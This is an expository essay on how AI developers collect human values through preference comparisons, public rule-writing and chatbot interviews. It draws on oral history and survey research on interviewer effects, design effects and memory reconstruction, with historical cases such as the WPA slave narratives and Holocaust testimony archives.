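# Interviewer effects and memory reconstruction in collecting human values for AI training

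## How human values are collected for AI training

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text in enormous collections of writing. This training doesn't settle how a model should respond to users, such as when it should refuse, how blunt it should be, or whether it should take a side on immigration. Developers settle some of these questions by paying people to compare the model's outputs, inviting the public to propose or rank principles, and interviewing people, sometimes with a chatbot as the interviewer.

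Each of these methods is an elicitation protocol, the full procedure for obtaining an answer: who asks, the wording and order of the items, what appears on the screen, any follow-up questions, and how the answer is recorded. Developers observe only people's answers, not their values, and a different protocol might have produced different answers. Survey researchers and oral historians were working on this problem decades before developers began training chatbots.

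Oral history is the collection and study of historical information through recorded interviews, usually with people who took part in or witnessed the events. In 1946 the psychologist David Boder took a wire recorder to Europe and interviewed displaced persons, most of them Holocaust survivors. In 1948 the historian Allan Nevins set up an oral history office at Columbia University, and tape recorders made the method widespread in the 1960s and 1970s. Historians could now record people who had left few documents, though they have long worried about how far to trust these accounts.

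Oral historians call the person who answers questions the narrator. Survey researchers say respondent, a word that also covers people paid to label chatbot outputs. Three findings from oral history matter here. A narrator's testimony depends on who is asking. The interviewer and the narrator create the account together, so a transcript contains more than what the narrator had already prepared to say. Narrators also reconstruct the past as they recall it, partly from what they have come to believe since.

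These findings do not apply equally to every way of collecting values. The dominant method, comparing two outputs, usually has no interviewer. It also requires very little autobiographical memory, because the annotator (a respondent who judges or labels material for pay) is judging text on a screen. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, liken labelling to a web survey that people fill in alone rather than with an interviewer. Findings about how narrators adjust to the historian who interviews them are only remotely relevant to such work. They are much more relevant to interviews by chatbot, though someone would have to check that they hold there too.

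### Comparing two outputs

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three stages. First, annotators mark which output they prefer in each pair they are shown. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices and give any output a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

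In one comparison from data that OpenAI released in 2025, a user asks whether people should stop eating beef. Output A covers environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and leaves the decision to the user. Output B describes eating beef as a personal right and outside pressure as having no place in the decision.

The annotator sees the question, the two outputs and an instruction, such as to pick the more helpful one. Eckman and her co-authors describe four steps in answering a survey question, which fit this task fairly well. The annotator works out what "helpful" means here (comprehension), recalls whatever seems relevant about beef or preachy chatbots (retrieval), weighs it (integration), and turns the result into a click on one of the available buttons (mapping). Many labelling screens have no option to skip or to answer "don't know", although the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT,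 a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, did.

When an annotator chooses between two outputs, the dataset gains a row with the user's question, the preferred output, the rejected one, and perhaps a code number for the annotator. The row doesn't record why the annotator chose that output, how strong the preference was, or whether the annotator hesitated or disliked both. Survey organisations often keep some of this kind of information, such as the time a respondent spends on each screen, and call it paradata. Eckman and colleagues suggest that labelling projects could use paradata to spot careless work, but they warn about privacy.

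More information is lost when annotators disagree. In OpenAI's study, fourteen people ranked a set of answers to the beef question that included A and B. Seven put A above B, six put B above A, and one called it a tie. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes majority voting as a common way to arrive at a single "true" label. Under that rule, A wins and the other seven judgments are discarded. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers may also filter out or downweight items on which annotators disagree a lot. The reward model's single score then doesn't show the disagreement, which is arguably the most informative part of the data on a question like the one about beef.

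*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, includes much of the information that ordinary comparison data lacks. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, who first completed a survey about their background, their values and how a language model should behave. Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models. A participant typed an opening message, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something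 controversial in their community or country.

Every PRISM rating carries a pseudonymous code that links it to the person's survey answers and other ratings. Researchers can therefore check whether someone rated similar conversations alike, which most preference datasets do not allow. The sample still leans White, Western and educated. Early results showed only a weak correlation between the importance people gave to qualities in the survey and their ratings of the same qualities after a conversation. This gives reason to question the assumption that different protocols measure the same thing. Kirk and colleagues think the topics, the models or the task design may explain the weak correlation, so it does not prove that either set of answers is wrong.

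### Asking the public for principles

The second route starts from written rules. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a language model uses a list of principles, called a constitution, to critique and revise its own outputs and to choose between them. This replaces part of the annotators' work, but people still have to write the principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to write them.

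For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults to mirror the US population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The invitation was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants used Polis, a website for large-scale deliberation, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

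No interviewer took part, but the researchers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made a material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and mainly the first voters would have seen the seeds. But the seeds evidently did steer what people wrote, since participants in the researchers' own pilots without seeds were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise.

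A good deal of editing followed. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with proposals that the training method could not act on, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". The researchers then sorted voters into opinion groups (there turned out to be two) and scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in each group:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

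The score, called group-aware consensus, is low if either group dislikes the statement, however large the other group is. Agreement of 90% in one group and 80% in the other gives 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The cut-off fell there because the team wanted the public constitution to contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, to avoid disrupting the training. The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

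Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public constitution shared roughly half its concepts with the company's own and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. The team had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. The record includes participants' statements and votes but not the reasons for their votes, and statements that sharply divided the two groups were not used to train the model.

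For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, judged individual cases instead of reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. Each person was given between five and twenty synthetic prompts for which the right behaviour is open to dispute. They ranked four candidate responses to each prompt and explained the ranking, in their native language if they wished. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) adds that participants scored six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria, which no other participant saw.

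To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec itself.

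A researcher and an automated system each turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credited several improvements in the September 2025 version of the Spec to this public input. It gave no such credit in the entries for the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates, although *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in.

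OpenAI released the rankings, the written reasons and the scored criteria. Hitzig and colleagues also condensed the criteria from an average of about fifteen per prompt to at most four that do not conflict. They say the condensed list often reflects the dominant views in the pool. In a follow-up test, people preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The full and condensed lists did about equally well.

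### Interviewing people

In an interview, the next question can depend on the last answer. The interviewer opens a topic and then probes by asking for more detail, a reason or a clarification. Either a person or a language model can do this, but a language model can do it at far greater scale. Anthropic (2026) reports a study of 81,000 users of its Claude models, conducted through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer.

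An interview produces a recording or transcript, which analysts reduce to themes, counts and a few quotations. Developers could train on the transcripts, or draft principles from the themes and train on those, much as in the second route. The link between interviews and a finished model is looser than in RLHF. Anthropic describes its interviews and surveys as efforts to gain understanding and input from the public, which doesn't commit it to any particular use in training.

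Transcribing an interview removes tone and hesitation, and summarizing the transcript tends to remove the questions. Suppose several respondents mention their families only after the interviewer asks what they would do with a free evening. The summary lists "more time with family" as something people want from AI but omits the question about the evening. Anyone who later writes a principle from that summary cannot tell whether respondents raised the concern themselves or the interviewer drew it out. Interviewers also ask for stories ("tell me about a time when AI let you down"), so respondents rely on memory more than they would when comparing two outputs on a screen.

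### Random and systematic error

All these protocols produce some error, and adding respondents cures only one kind of it. Write a person's answer as

answer = view + *b* + *e*

where the view is what the person would report under an ideal protocol, *b* is a push that the protocol gives to everybody, and *e* is an accident of the occasion, such as a misread word or a click on the wrong button. (The formula assumes a settled view to begin with, which is not always safe.) The accidents point in all directions. Average them over *n* independent respondents and their typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many people halve it. The push *b* does not shrink. If a leading question adds five points to support for a rule, it adds five points in a sample of a hundred and five in a sample of a million. Statisticians call *e* random error and *b* systematic error.

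High agreement among annotators does not protect against *b*. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

A very large sample doesn't prevent question format from affecting answers either. For Anthropic's survey of the American public, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people in late 2025, giving a margin of sampling error of ±0.6 percentage points nationally (±9.1 for Wyoming alone). Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases. They could then select any number of fears from a list of 20 possible harms, and 64% were worried about job loss. Because the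 first question limited the number of answers and the second did not, these results don't show that fear is more widespread than hope. Anthropic warns that the two sets of numbers are not comparable. The margin of ±0.6 points accounts only for chance differences in who was sampled, not for the effect of the question format.

Averaging people's judgments removes real differences between them as well as error. Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions under which pooling annotators' judgments recovers a true signal: the annotators share an understanding of what they are evaluating, they hold stable views about it, and the interface does not distort those views. When these conditions hold, disagreement is mostly random error. The seven-to-six split over beef may include a mistake or two, but several of those people wrote that they cared about personal freedom and others that they wanted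 balanced information. Adding more annotators would not remove that difference.

How a developer organises the interviews can also affect whether an influence behaves like *b* or like *e*. If two hundred human interviewers each have their own manner, much of their influence will cancel out, provided they do not all lean the same way. But when one chatbot conducts every interview, its manner affects every transcript, and even 81,000 interviews would not dilute its influence.

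## How the interviewer's identity changes answers

In the late 1930s the Works Progress Administration (WPA), a US agency that created jobs during the Depression, paid writers to interview more than two thousand people who had lived under slavery. Most of the writers were white, and most of the interviews took place in the segregated South. Two of the writers, one white and one Black, interviewed Susan Hamlin of Charleston, South Carolina, who was about a hundred years old, and recorded very different accounts.

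The white writer was Jessie Butler. Hamlin heard Butler asking for her and assumed that she came from the welfare office, which had helped Hamlin until it closed. Butler noted that she did not correct this impression. History Matters' *Interview with Ex-Slave*, an annotated transcript for students, suggests that Hamlin may have hoped for support, and that she gave a view of slavery that would not offend a white visitor. She told Butler that her owner, a bank president named Edward Fuller, was a good man and that the children wept when he died. When she mentioned that Fuller kept the seven dollars a month she earned by minding children, Butler asked whether that wasn't fair, since he fed and clothed her, and Hamlin agreed.

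Hamlin told Augustus Ladson, the Black writer, about violence. In his transcript, History Matters' *Ex-Slave 101 Years of Age*, she describes a laundress called Clory who threw her mistress out of the laundry and received the worst beating Hamlin ever saw. She also describes women being whipped while hanging from ceilings, and people screaming day and night as owners sold their relatives. Her father's master whipped him on a Sunday. The next day, her father took the master into the woods, gave him the same number of lashes, tied him to a tree and escaped north by ship.

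Many of the plain facts are the same in both transcripts: Fuller and his bank, the house on St Philip Street, the three boys and three girls in the family, the wartime move to Aiken. Hamlin told both writers that Fuller did not want to sell his slaves and that other owners did sell theirs. Her judgments changed much more. She told Ladson that white people were "brazen" and had driven the Indians off their own land. She told Butler that God had taken the land from the Indians because they forgot Him. On childbirth, she told Ladson that a woman who delivered at eight in the morning had to be back at work by noon. Butler asked whether owners took good care of women when their babies were born, and Hamlin replied that if you want fat chickens you have to feed them. (This is hardly praise, but Butler could take it as a yes.)

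Hamlin was probably franker with Ladson than with Butler, but Ladson's version may be distorted too. She complained to Butler about a man from the government who had come a month earlier, asked whether white people did this and that, and paid her a dime for "most a book". If that man was Ladson, he may have asked leading questions too. The two interviews also differed in the writer's sex and in what Hamlin thought the visit was for, and one came before the other. Because Hamlin was the narrator in both, differences between narrators can't explain why the accounts differ, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the interviewer's race from the effects of these other differences.

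The historians John Blassingame and Paul Escott concluded from the wider collection that former slaves tended to speak more critically of slavery to Black interviewers. Many interviews make this pattern more believable than a single pair can, but comparing them introduces other complications. Black interviewers worked mainly in a few states, so comparing interviewers by race also means comparing places. Many narrators were poor and depended on relief, which they had more reason to associate with a white visitor. The writers usually worked from notes, and some state offices edited the narratives before sending them to Washington. A mild account of slavery may therefore partly reflect the writer's or editor's choices as well as the narrator's caution.

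### Experiments on gender and race

Randomly assigning interviewers to respondents removes many of these complications. *Does matching interviewer and respondent gender improve data quality* (Hathi, Coffey and colleagues, 2025) describes a telephone survey that did this in Rajasthan, a state in western India with strongly patriarchal norms. The researchers generated phone numbers and randomly gave each one to a male or a female interviewer. Between August 2016 and May 2017, male interviewers questioned 1,143 men and female interviewers questioned 1,595. The questions covered the status of women, including veiling and seclusion.

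In Rajasthan, Hathi and her co-authors found no significant difference in how egalitarian men sounded to female and male interviewers. They had expected men to sound more egalitarian to women, as earlier telephone surveys in the United States and Mexico City and a face-to-face survey in Morocco had found. The Inter-American Development Bank's *How Can Interviewer Characteristics Skew Survey Responses?* (2025), which summarizes Guizzo-Altube and Scartascini's *Gender-based Research and Interviewer Effects* (2024), reports that people in Latin America and the Caribbean more readily endorse traditional or discriminatory views of gender to male interviewers.

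They attribute this to conservative views being so widely accepted there that a man has little reason to hide them from a woman. On this account, the interviewer's gender changes an answer only when the respondent expects the interviewer to disapprove. That seems plausible, but the study had just eight interviewers, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The female interviewers in Rajasthan also got higher response rates and were better at reaching some minority populations. This complicates any comparison, because two interviewers can report different answers by persuading different people to take part. Researchers have raised the same possibility about Black and white interviewers in the United States.

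The Mexican study offers another possible explanation for its result, which is that a woman's voice might remind men of egalitarian views they already held. In the four-step model of answering that Eckman and colleagues apply to labelling, a man who hides his view edits his answer at the last step, when he maps it onto the available options. A man who remembers his daughter's career because a woman is asking retrieves something different at the second step. His answer differs from the one he would have given a male interviewer, but he isn't hiding anything. A survey that records only the final answers can't distinguish these two men, and it isn't obvious that a developer should prefer the answer the second man would have given a male interviewer.

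In studies from the United States, the interviewer's race mostly affects answers about race, just as the interviewer's gender mostly affects answers about gender. The respondent has to perceive the trait, correctly or not, and this doesn't always happen. When researchers ask white respondents what race they think the interviewer is, more than 30% may give no answer, and most studies then exclude them.

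*Interviewer effects in public health surveys*, a review of work on race, ethnicity and gender, adds sensitive behaviour such as drug use to the topics vulnerable to interviewer effects. It found surprisingly little evidence that matching interviewers to respondents improves response rates or the validity of the data. Matching can also make differences between groups harder to interpret. If Black interviewers question only Black respondents and white interviewers question only white respondents, the two groups' answers could differ because of their views or because of their interviewers.

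West and Blom (2017), in *Explaining Interviewer Effects*, reviewed research on every stage of a survey, from listing and recruiting people to recording and processing their answers. *The most successful interviewers in income questions* reports that this review found sensitive and open-ended questions especially prone to interviewer effects. Stefkovics and Ligeti, in *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?*, add attitude questions and complex questions, also based on earlier evidence. An interview about how a chatbot should handle race, religion or sex could easily have all four features, while a question about how many hours someone uses a chatbot each week has almost none.

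### Interviewer variance and the design effect

Survey statisticians also measure interviewers' influence without asking which trait or habit causes it. Suppose *k* interviewers each question *m* randomly assigned people, giving *n* = *km* answers. Write each answer as

answer = μ + *u* + *r*

where μ is the overall average, *u* is the push from a particular interviewer, and *r* is everything else that makes one respondent's answer differ from another's. All *m* people who talk to the same interviewer share the same *u*. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance σ² that comes from interviewers:

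ρ = variance of *u* / (variance of *u* + variance of *r*)

If ρ is 0, answers don't depend on which interviewer a respondent gets, and if ρ is 1, everyone who talks to the same interviewer gives the same answer.

Now take the average of all the answers. The *r* terms cancel out over *n* respondents, but the *u* terms can only cancel out over *k* interviewers. Since the variance of *u* is ρσ² and the variance of *r* is (1 − ρ)σ²,

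variance of the average = ρσ²/*k* + (1 − ρ)σ²/(*km*) = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Without interviewer influence, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects* (2005) explains that the statistician Leslie Kish worked it out for clustered samples in general. With ρ = 0.02 and *m* = 50, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so 1,000 interviews carry as much information as about 505 (1,000/1.98) would without interviewer influence.

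Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, put the usual range of ρ at 0.001 to 0.20, with medians typically below 0.02. They use the same example and note that the standard error grows by about 40%. West, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Interviewer Effects in Live Video and Prerecorded Video Interviewing*, list average values of ρ from earlier studies. The last two columns of this table follow from the formula, with 50 interviews per interviewer:

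| Subject of the questions | Average ρ | Design effect | What 1,000 interviews are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and social attitudes | 0.004 | 1.20 | 836 |
| Health | 0.006 | 1.29 | 773 |
| Various, with standardised interviewing | 0.018 | 1.88 | 531 |
| Job attitudes | 0.02 | 1.98 | 505 |
| Various, with conversational interviewing | 0.030 | 2.47 | 405 |
| Fertility | 0.07 | 4.43 | 226 |

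In this comparison, ρ was higher in conversational interviewing, where interviewers can explain a question in their own words. Surprisingly, the lowest value comes from political and social attitudes, which should be susceptible to interviewer effects. The studies differ in too many ways to rank the topics by these figures. The estimates are also unreliable. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* examined nine surveys and found that estimates of ρ were unstable even with 30 to 40 interviewers.

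Hiring more interviewers helps more than having the same ones do more interviews. As the number of interviews per interviewer (*m*) grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of *k*/ρ, where *k* is the number of interviewers. Twenty interviewers with a ρ of 0.02 can produce the equivalent of at most 1,000 independent interviews, however many people they question. At the same ρ, the limit for a single interviewer, whether a person or a chatbot, is 50.

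A small ρ can conceal a large effect of identity. Suppose half the interviewers are men and half are women, and 40% of respondents endorse a traditional view to the men but only 30% to the women. Each interviewer is then five points from the average of 35%, so the variance between interviewers is 0.05² = 0.0025. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer at 35% is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, so ρ is 0.0025 / 0.2275, or about 0.011. Yet an all-male team would have reported 40% and an all-female team 30%, and in either case ρ would have been zero. A bias shared by every interviewer is part of the systematic error *b*, which ρ doesn't measure.

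West, Ong and their colleagues found something similar when they randomly assigned volunteers from online panels to a live video interview or a web survey with recorded video questions. The same eight interviewers appeared in both, so faces and voices stayed the same, but the interviewers could react only in the live interviews. The average ρ was about the same, 0.013 for 279 live interviews and 0.012 for 345 recorded ones, but people were less likely to disclose sensitive information in the live interviews. This effect seems to have been similar across interviewers, which is why it barely shows up in ρ.

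Among 43 measures, the clearest interviewer effect was on whether people had ever done volunteer work, where ρ was 0.084 in the live interviews and zero in the recorded ones. One interviewer stood out, with only 54% of their live respondents saying they felt very comfortable and two saying they felt unable to answer honestly. This interviewer's behaviour may have affected answers more than any visible trait did. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effects of an interviewer's race or gender, because most of the questions were about matters such as food, money, sport and sex. The results do suggest that a recorded face adds little interviewer variance on ordinary survey questions, though the experiment had only eight interviewers.

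### Who takes the interviewer's place in AI data work

Some projects that collect values for AI training use a human interviewer or someone in a very similar role. In *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, that person was a focus group moderator. The researchers held eight video sessions with 44 people in the United States, with two sessions each for women, Latina/o/x, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Before the sessions, participants rated sample chatbot conversations on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and explained their ratings. They then discussed the samples for 90 minutes and privately rated them again.

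A professional American moderator with expertise in both facilitation and language models ran each session. Bergman and her co-authors say they chose someone with these skills to help write the discussion guides and deal with unexpected questions. They don't mention matching the moderator to the participants by race or gender, but they did have experts on hateful speech towards each group suggest themes for the sample conversations. Other experts on each group checked the resulting rules against what participants had said. A researcher also attended every session but did not appear on participants' screens.

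The choice of moderator could matter because, in surveys, the interviewer's race or gender affects answers most on the kinds of question these groups discussed. The African American group considered a chatbot's explanation of why African Americans are underrepresented in tech, and the women's group considered its explanation of the gender wage gap. However, at least one participant spoke frankly about the digital divide, saying that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools."

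The sessions produced 38 rules for chatbots. When the researchers sorted the rules into categories, impartiality accounted for 21% of the entries, compared with 4% for the rules behind DeepMind's Sparrow and none for those behind Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people from groups whose experiences others have long dismissed may care especially about fairness. Impartiality may instead be a safe thing to ask for in front of strangers and a professional moderator. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The ratings before and after the discussion could show whether people's answers changed during a session, but not whether the moderator or the other participants caused the change.

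Matching the moderator to the group might not have solved the problem. Olson and her co-authors warn that interviewers from a respondent's own community may know the respondent personally, which can make sensitive subjects harder to discuss. A direct test would randomly assign moderators of different backgrounds to similar groups and compare the rules the groups produce. It would need far more than eight sessions, and probably dozens of moderators, because ρ is unstable even with 30 or 40 interviewers. STELA was not designed for this, and no one appears to have run such a test on AI rules.

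Ordinary labelling has no moderator, which should remove much of the pressure. *Mode effects on survey item measurement* (Tomova, Silverwood and Wright, 2026), a review of experiments on survey modes, found that larger differences between modes were more common on sensitive questions and when one mode involved an interviewer more than the other. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) translates survey errors into labelling terms and replaces interviewer effects with annotator effects, meaning differences between the people who do the labelling.

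But annotators still know that someone is asking. They work through a platform that pays them, often for a client in a richer country. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter note that many earn less than the minimum wage and have no job security. Their situation somewhat resembles that of Hamlin, who thought her visitor might be able to restore her welfare payments. An annotator who wants more work might choose the output that the client seems to prefer, even when the instructions ask for a personal opinion. This is an argument by analogy, and the effect could be much weaker or absent because annotators can't see the client and may know very little about them.

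Sometimes the company itself asks the questions. Anthropic invited people to help choose rules for "our AI Chatbot", and it later used its own model to interview its own users. BIT, a behavioural science consultancy, worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to run a public forum on AI that Meta sponsored. If companies affect answers the way human interviewers do, their names should have the most effect on answers about the companies themselves, such as whether a chatbot should criticise its maker or how far people trust AI firms to set the rules. The name should matter much less when someone judges whether an answer about beef is balanced.

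A developer could cheaply test whether its name changes people's answers by randomly assigning participants to see the same questions under the company's name, a university's name or no name. No published experiment on AI preference data appears to have done this. Without such a test, all of a company's respondents see the same name, so comparing their answers can't reveal its effect.

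## How interviewer and respondent produce an answer together

Even if a developer keeps the interviewer's race, gender and employer the same throughout a project, the answers can still depend on what the interviewer asks, follows up and lets drop. Oral historians regard the interviewer as a co-author of the account. Alessandro Portelli, an Italian oral historian, argues in *A Dialogical Relationship. An Approach to Oral History* that historians find most of their documents but help create oral sources, which would not exist in the same form if nobody had come to ask.

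In co-construction, the interviewer and respondent produce an answer together. Narrators influence the historian too. Portelli set out to study the labour movement of 1949 to 1953 in the industrial town of Terni, but many narrators insisted on connecting those years to the longer history of their families and town, and he ended up writing a history that ran from 1831 to 1985. Narrators also draw conclusions about the interviewer. A farmer in Tuscany worked out Portelli's politics because he "didn't ask me about priests".

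The American historian Michael Frisch called this "a shared authority" in his 1990 book of that name. In *Disrupting authority*, the US National Council on Public History explains that the interviewer's authority shows in the questions and the narrator's in the answers. According to *Shared Authority, Living Archives, and the Problem of Academic Gatekeeping*, Frisch later said that "sharing authority" implies that scholars own it and may give some of it to others, whereas in his view any interview already has two authorities. This applies fairly well to AI companies that consult the public. A company can decide how much say people get over its rules, but its questions will influence their answers either way.

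Co-construction can mean that the question affects the reply, or that it affects what the respondent thinks. Some notation helps to separate these claims. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *YIELD*, assembled 2,281 human dialogues for training AI interviewers, 1,383 of them oral histories. They model an interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that has to act without seeing everything that matters. At turn *t* the respondent has some hidden information *X*ₜ, such as knowledge, opinions or preferences. The interviewer says *A*ₜ, and the respondent's reply *O*ₜ₊₁ depends on both:

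*O*ₜ₊₁ depends on (*X*ₜ, *A*ₜ)

Oral historians would agree with this as far as it goes, since a different question draws a different reply from the same person. Many would add a second line:

*X*ₜ₊₁ depends on (*X*ₜ, *A*ₜ)

Here the question also changes the hidden information. De Lima and Yang allow for this by describing *X* as continuously changing, but they treat the interviewer's job as uncovering what the respondent already has. If only the first line holds, enough good questions should recover the respondent's view. If the second holds too, that view may have changed by the end of the interview, and a developer has to decide whether to train on the earlier view or the later one.

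### Two archives of the same history

Two large collections of Holocaust testimony suggest how much an institution's protocol matters. Yale's Fortunoff archive, which began in 1979, asked its small group of mostly academic interviewers to let survivors talk with minimal guidance. Steven Spielberg founded the Shoah Foundation, now at the University of Southern California, in 1994. It trained hundreds of interviewers in many countries, gave them elaborate guidelines, and usually had them meet the survivor before the recording.

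In *The Shape of Testimony*, Trainin, Keydar and Pinchevski (2026) compared 1,000 USC testimonies with 668 from Yale, all in English. They divided each transcript into fifteen equal parts and used a language model to label the topics and classify the interviewers' questions, checking samples by hand. USC interviewers asked longer and more frequent questions, especially early on, and relied more on "what", "who" and "when". Yale interviewers asked more questions that fitted none of the usual types, and survivors there gave longer answers in the first half of the interview.

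The protocols also seem to have affected how soon survivors reached the events that the archives were created to record. Survival in the ghetto was the top topic by the second of the fifteen parts at Yale, while childhood memories remained the top topic through the third part at USC. The average USC interview is also much longer (23,396 words against 13,622), so childhood was the top topic for roughly the first 4,700 words at USC and the first 900 at Yale.

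The last part of the interview shows the protocol's effect most directly. USC interviews end with the survivor discussing personal photographs, so "family memories" is the top topic in the last two parts. Yale interviews largely lack this segment. Someone who counted topics without knowing about the photographs might conclude that the USC survivors cared more about family.

Survivors weren't randomly assigned to an archive, so the differences can't all be attributed to the protocol. Most USC interviews date from 1994 to 1999, when survivors were older than those who spoke to Yale in its early years, and they took place in people's homes instead of on a campus. Interviews in both collections also follow the same order, from life before the war through persecution to liberation and its aftermath, and the gap in the length of answers narrowed towards the end.

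Trainin and colleagues attribute this convergence partly to the survivors themselves and partly to the chronology of what happened to them. If chronology explains much of the convergence, an interview about how a chatbot should discuss abortion may depend more on its protocol than these testimonies do, because the respondent has no sequence of events to return to when the questions lead elsewhere. This is only an inference from the archives, which contain no interviews of that kind.

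### Choosing the topic

Interviewers can influence the topic even when they ask very little. The historian Luisa Passerini recorded about sixty people, most of them workers, talking about life in Turin under fascism. She let them tell their life stories freely and then asked general questions about daily life. In an essay reprinted in *The Oral History Reader* (2013), she describes answers that at first seemed irrelevant. Some people told jokes, and others told their whole life stories but hardly mentioned fascism. Beppino, a worker at the car maker Lancia, described fascists waiting outside the factory to beat people up, then skipped more than fifteen years to the bombing of his street.

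Passerini came to think she had been asking the wrong questions of the transcripts. Historians were then arguing over whether the working class had consented to fascism or resisted it, and she had been reading the interviews for evidence of either. The interviewees talked mostly about jobs, marriage and children. When she looked at their attitudes to work, she found material on how people come to accept authority.

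After an interview ends, the interviewer or analyst can choose its topic again by deciding which passages to keep. While transcribing his Terni tapes, Portelli noticed that the passages he was skipping, because he didn't expect to use them, were mainly men's war stories and women's stories about looking after relatives in hospital. He eventually realised that the hospital stories resembled the war stories, because in both someone leaves home and confronts the state and its experts. An analyst who sorts interviews about AI into hopes and fears could likewise discard ten minutes about a sick parent because they fit neither category, even though the respondent may have said something about what care requires.

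### Asking for reasons

"Why do you think that?" looks like a harmless probe because it adds nothing to the subject. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested whether such probing changes people's answers. In December 2024 they asked 2,243 online respondents in the United States about two issues: whether undocumented immigrants who meet certain requirements should have a way to stay legally, and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the country. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions:

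- closed questions only, with seven answer options
- each closed question, then a fixed request to explain the answer
- each closed question, then an interview by a chatbot
- an interview by a chatbot on each issue, then the closed question
- interviews by a chatbot only

The chatbot was instructed to probe for specific reasons, find out how strong the opinion was, and avoid leading questions. After items on personality and politics, everyone answered the two closed questions again.

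Austin and colleagues measured polarisation by how far each answer lay from the midpoint of the scale. "Somewhat agree" is one step away and "agree" is two, so a person who moves from the first to the second scores +1. The table uses figures from the June 2025 draft to compare people who explained their choice with people who answered only the closed questions.

| Difference from closed questions only | Immigration | Tariffs |
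|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, after a fixed "why" | 6 points more | 3 points more |
| Changed their answer, after a chatbot interview | 13 points more | 8 points more |
| Moved away from the midpoint, after a fixed "why" | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| Moved away from the midpoint, after a chatbot interview | 0.064 | 0.045 |

People who chose an answer and then explained it to the chatbot became very slightly more polarised on both issues. A shift of 0.064 is equivalent to six more people in every hundred moving one step outward than inward. Answers also shifted outward after the fixed question, though the intervals for that shift include zero, so the polarisation probably comes more from explaining a choice already made than from talking to an AI. However, the chatbot does seem to have unsettled answers more than the fixed question did.

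Explaining a choice could have this effect in more than one way. Austin and colleagues suggest that people may search their memories for support for the answer they have just given. They may also deliberate, and find that they feel more strongly than they had realised. A developer would probably discount the new answer in the first case and prefer it in the second, but the two look identical in the data. Either way, the respondents gave their second answers after the chatbot had stopped asking about the issue, which is some evidence that questions can change *X* and not only the reply. Only minutes had passed, so the change may not have lasted.

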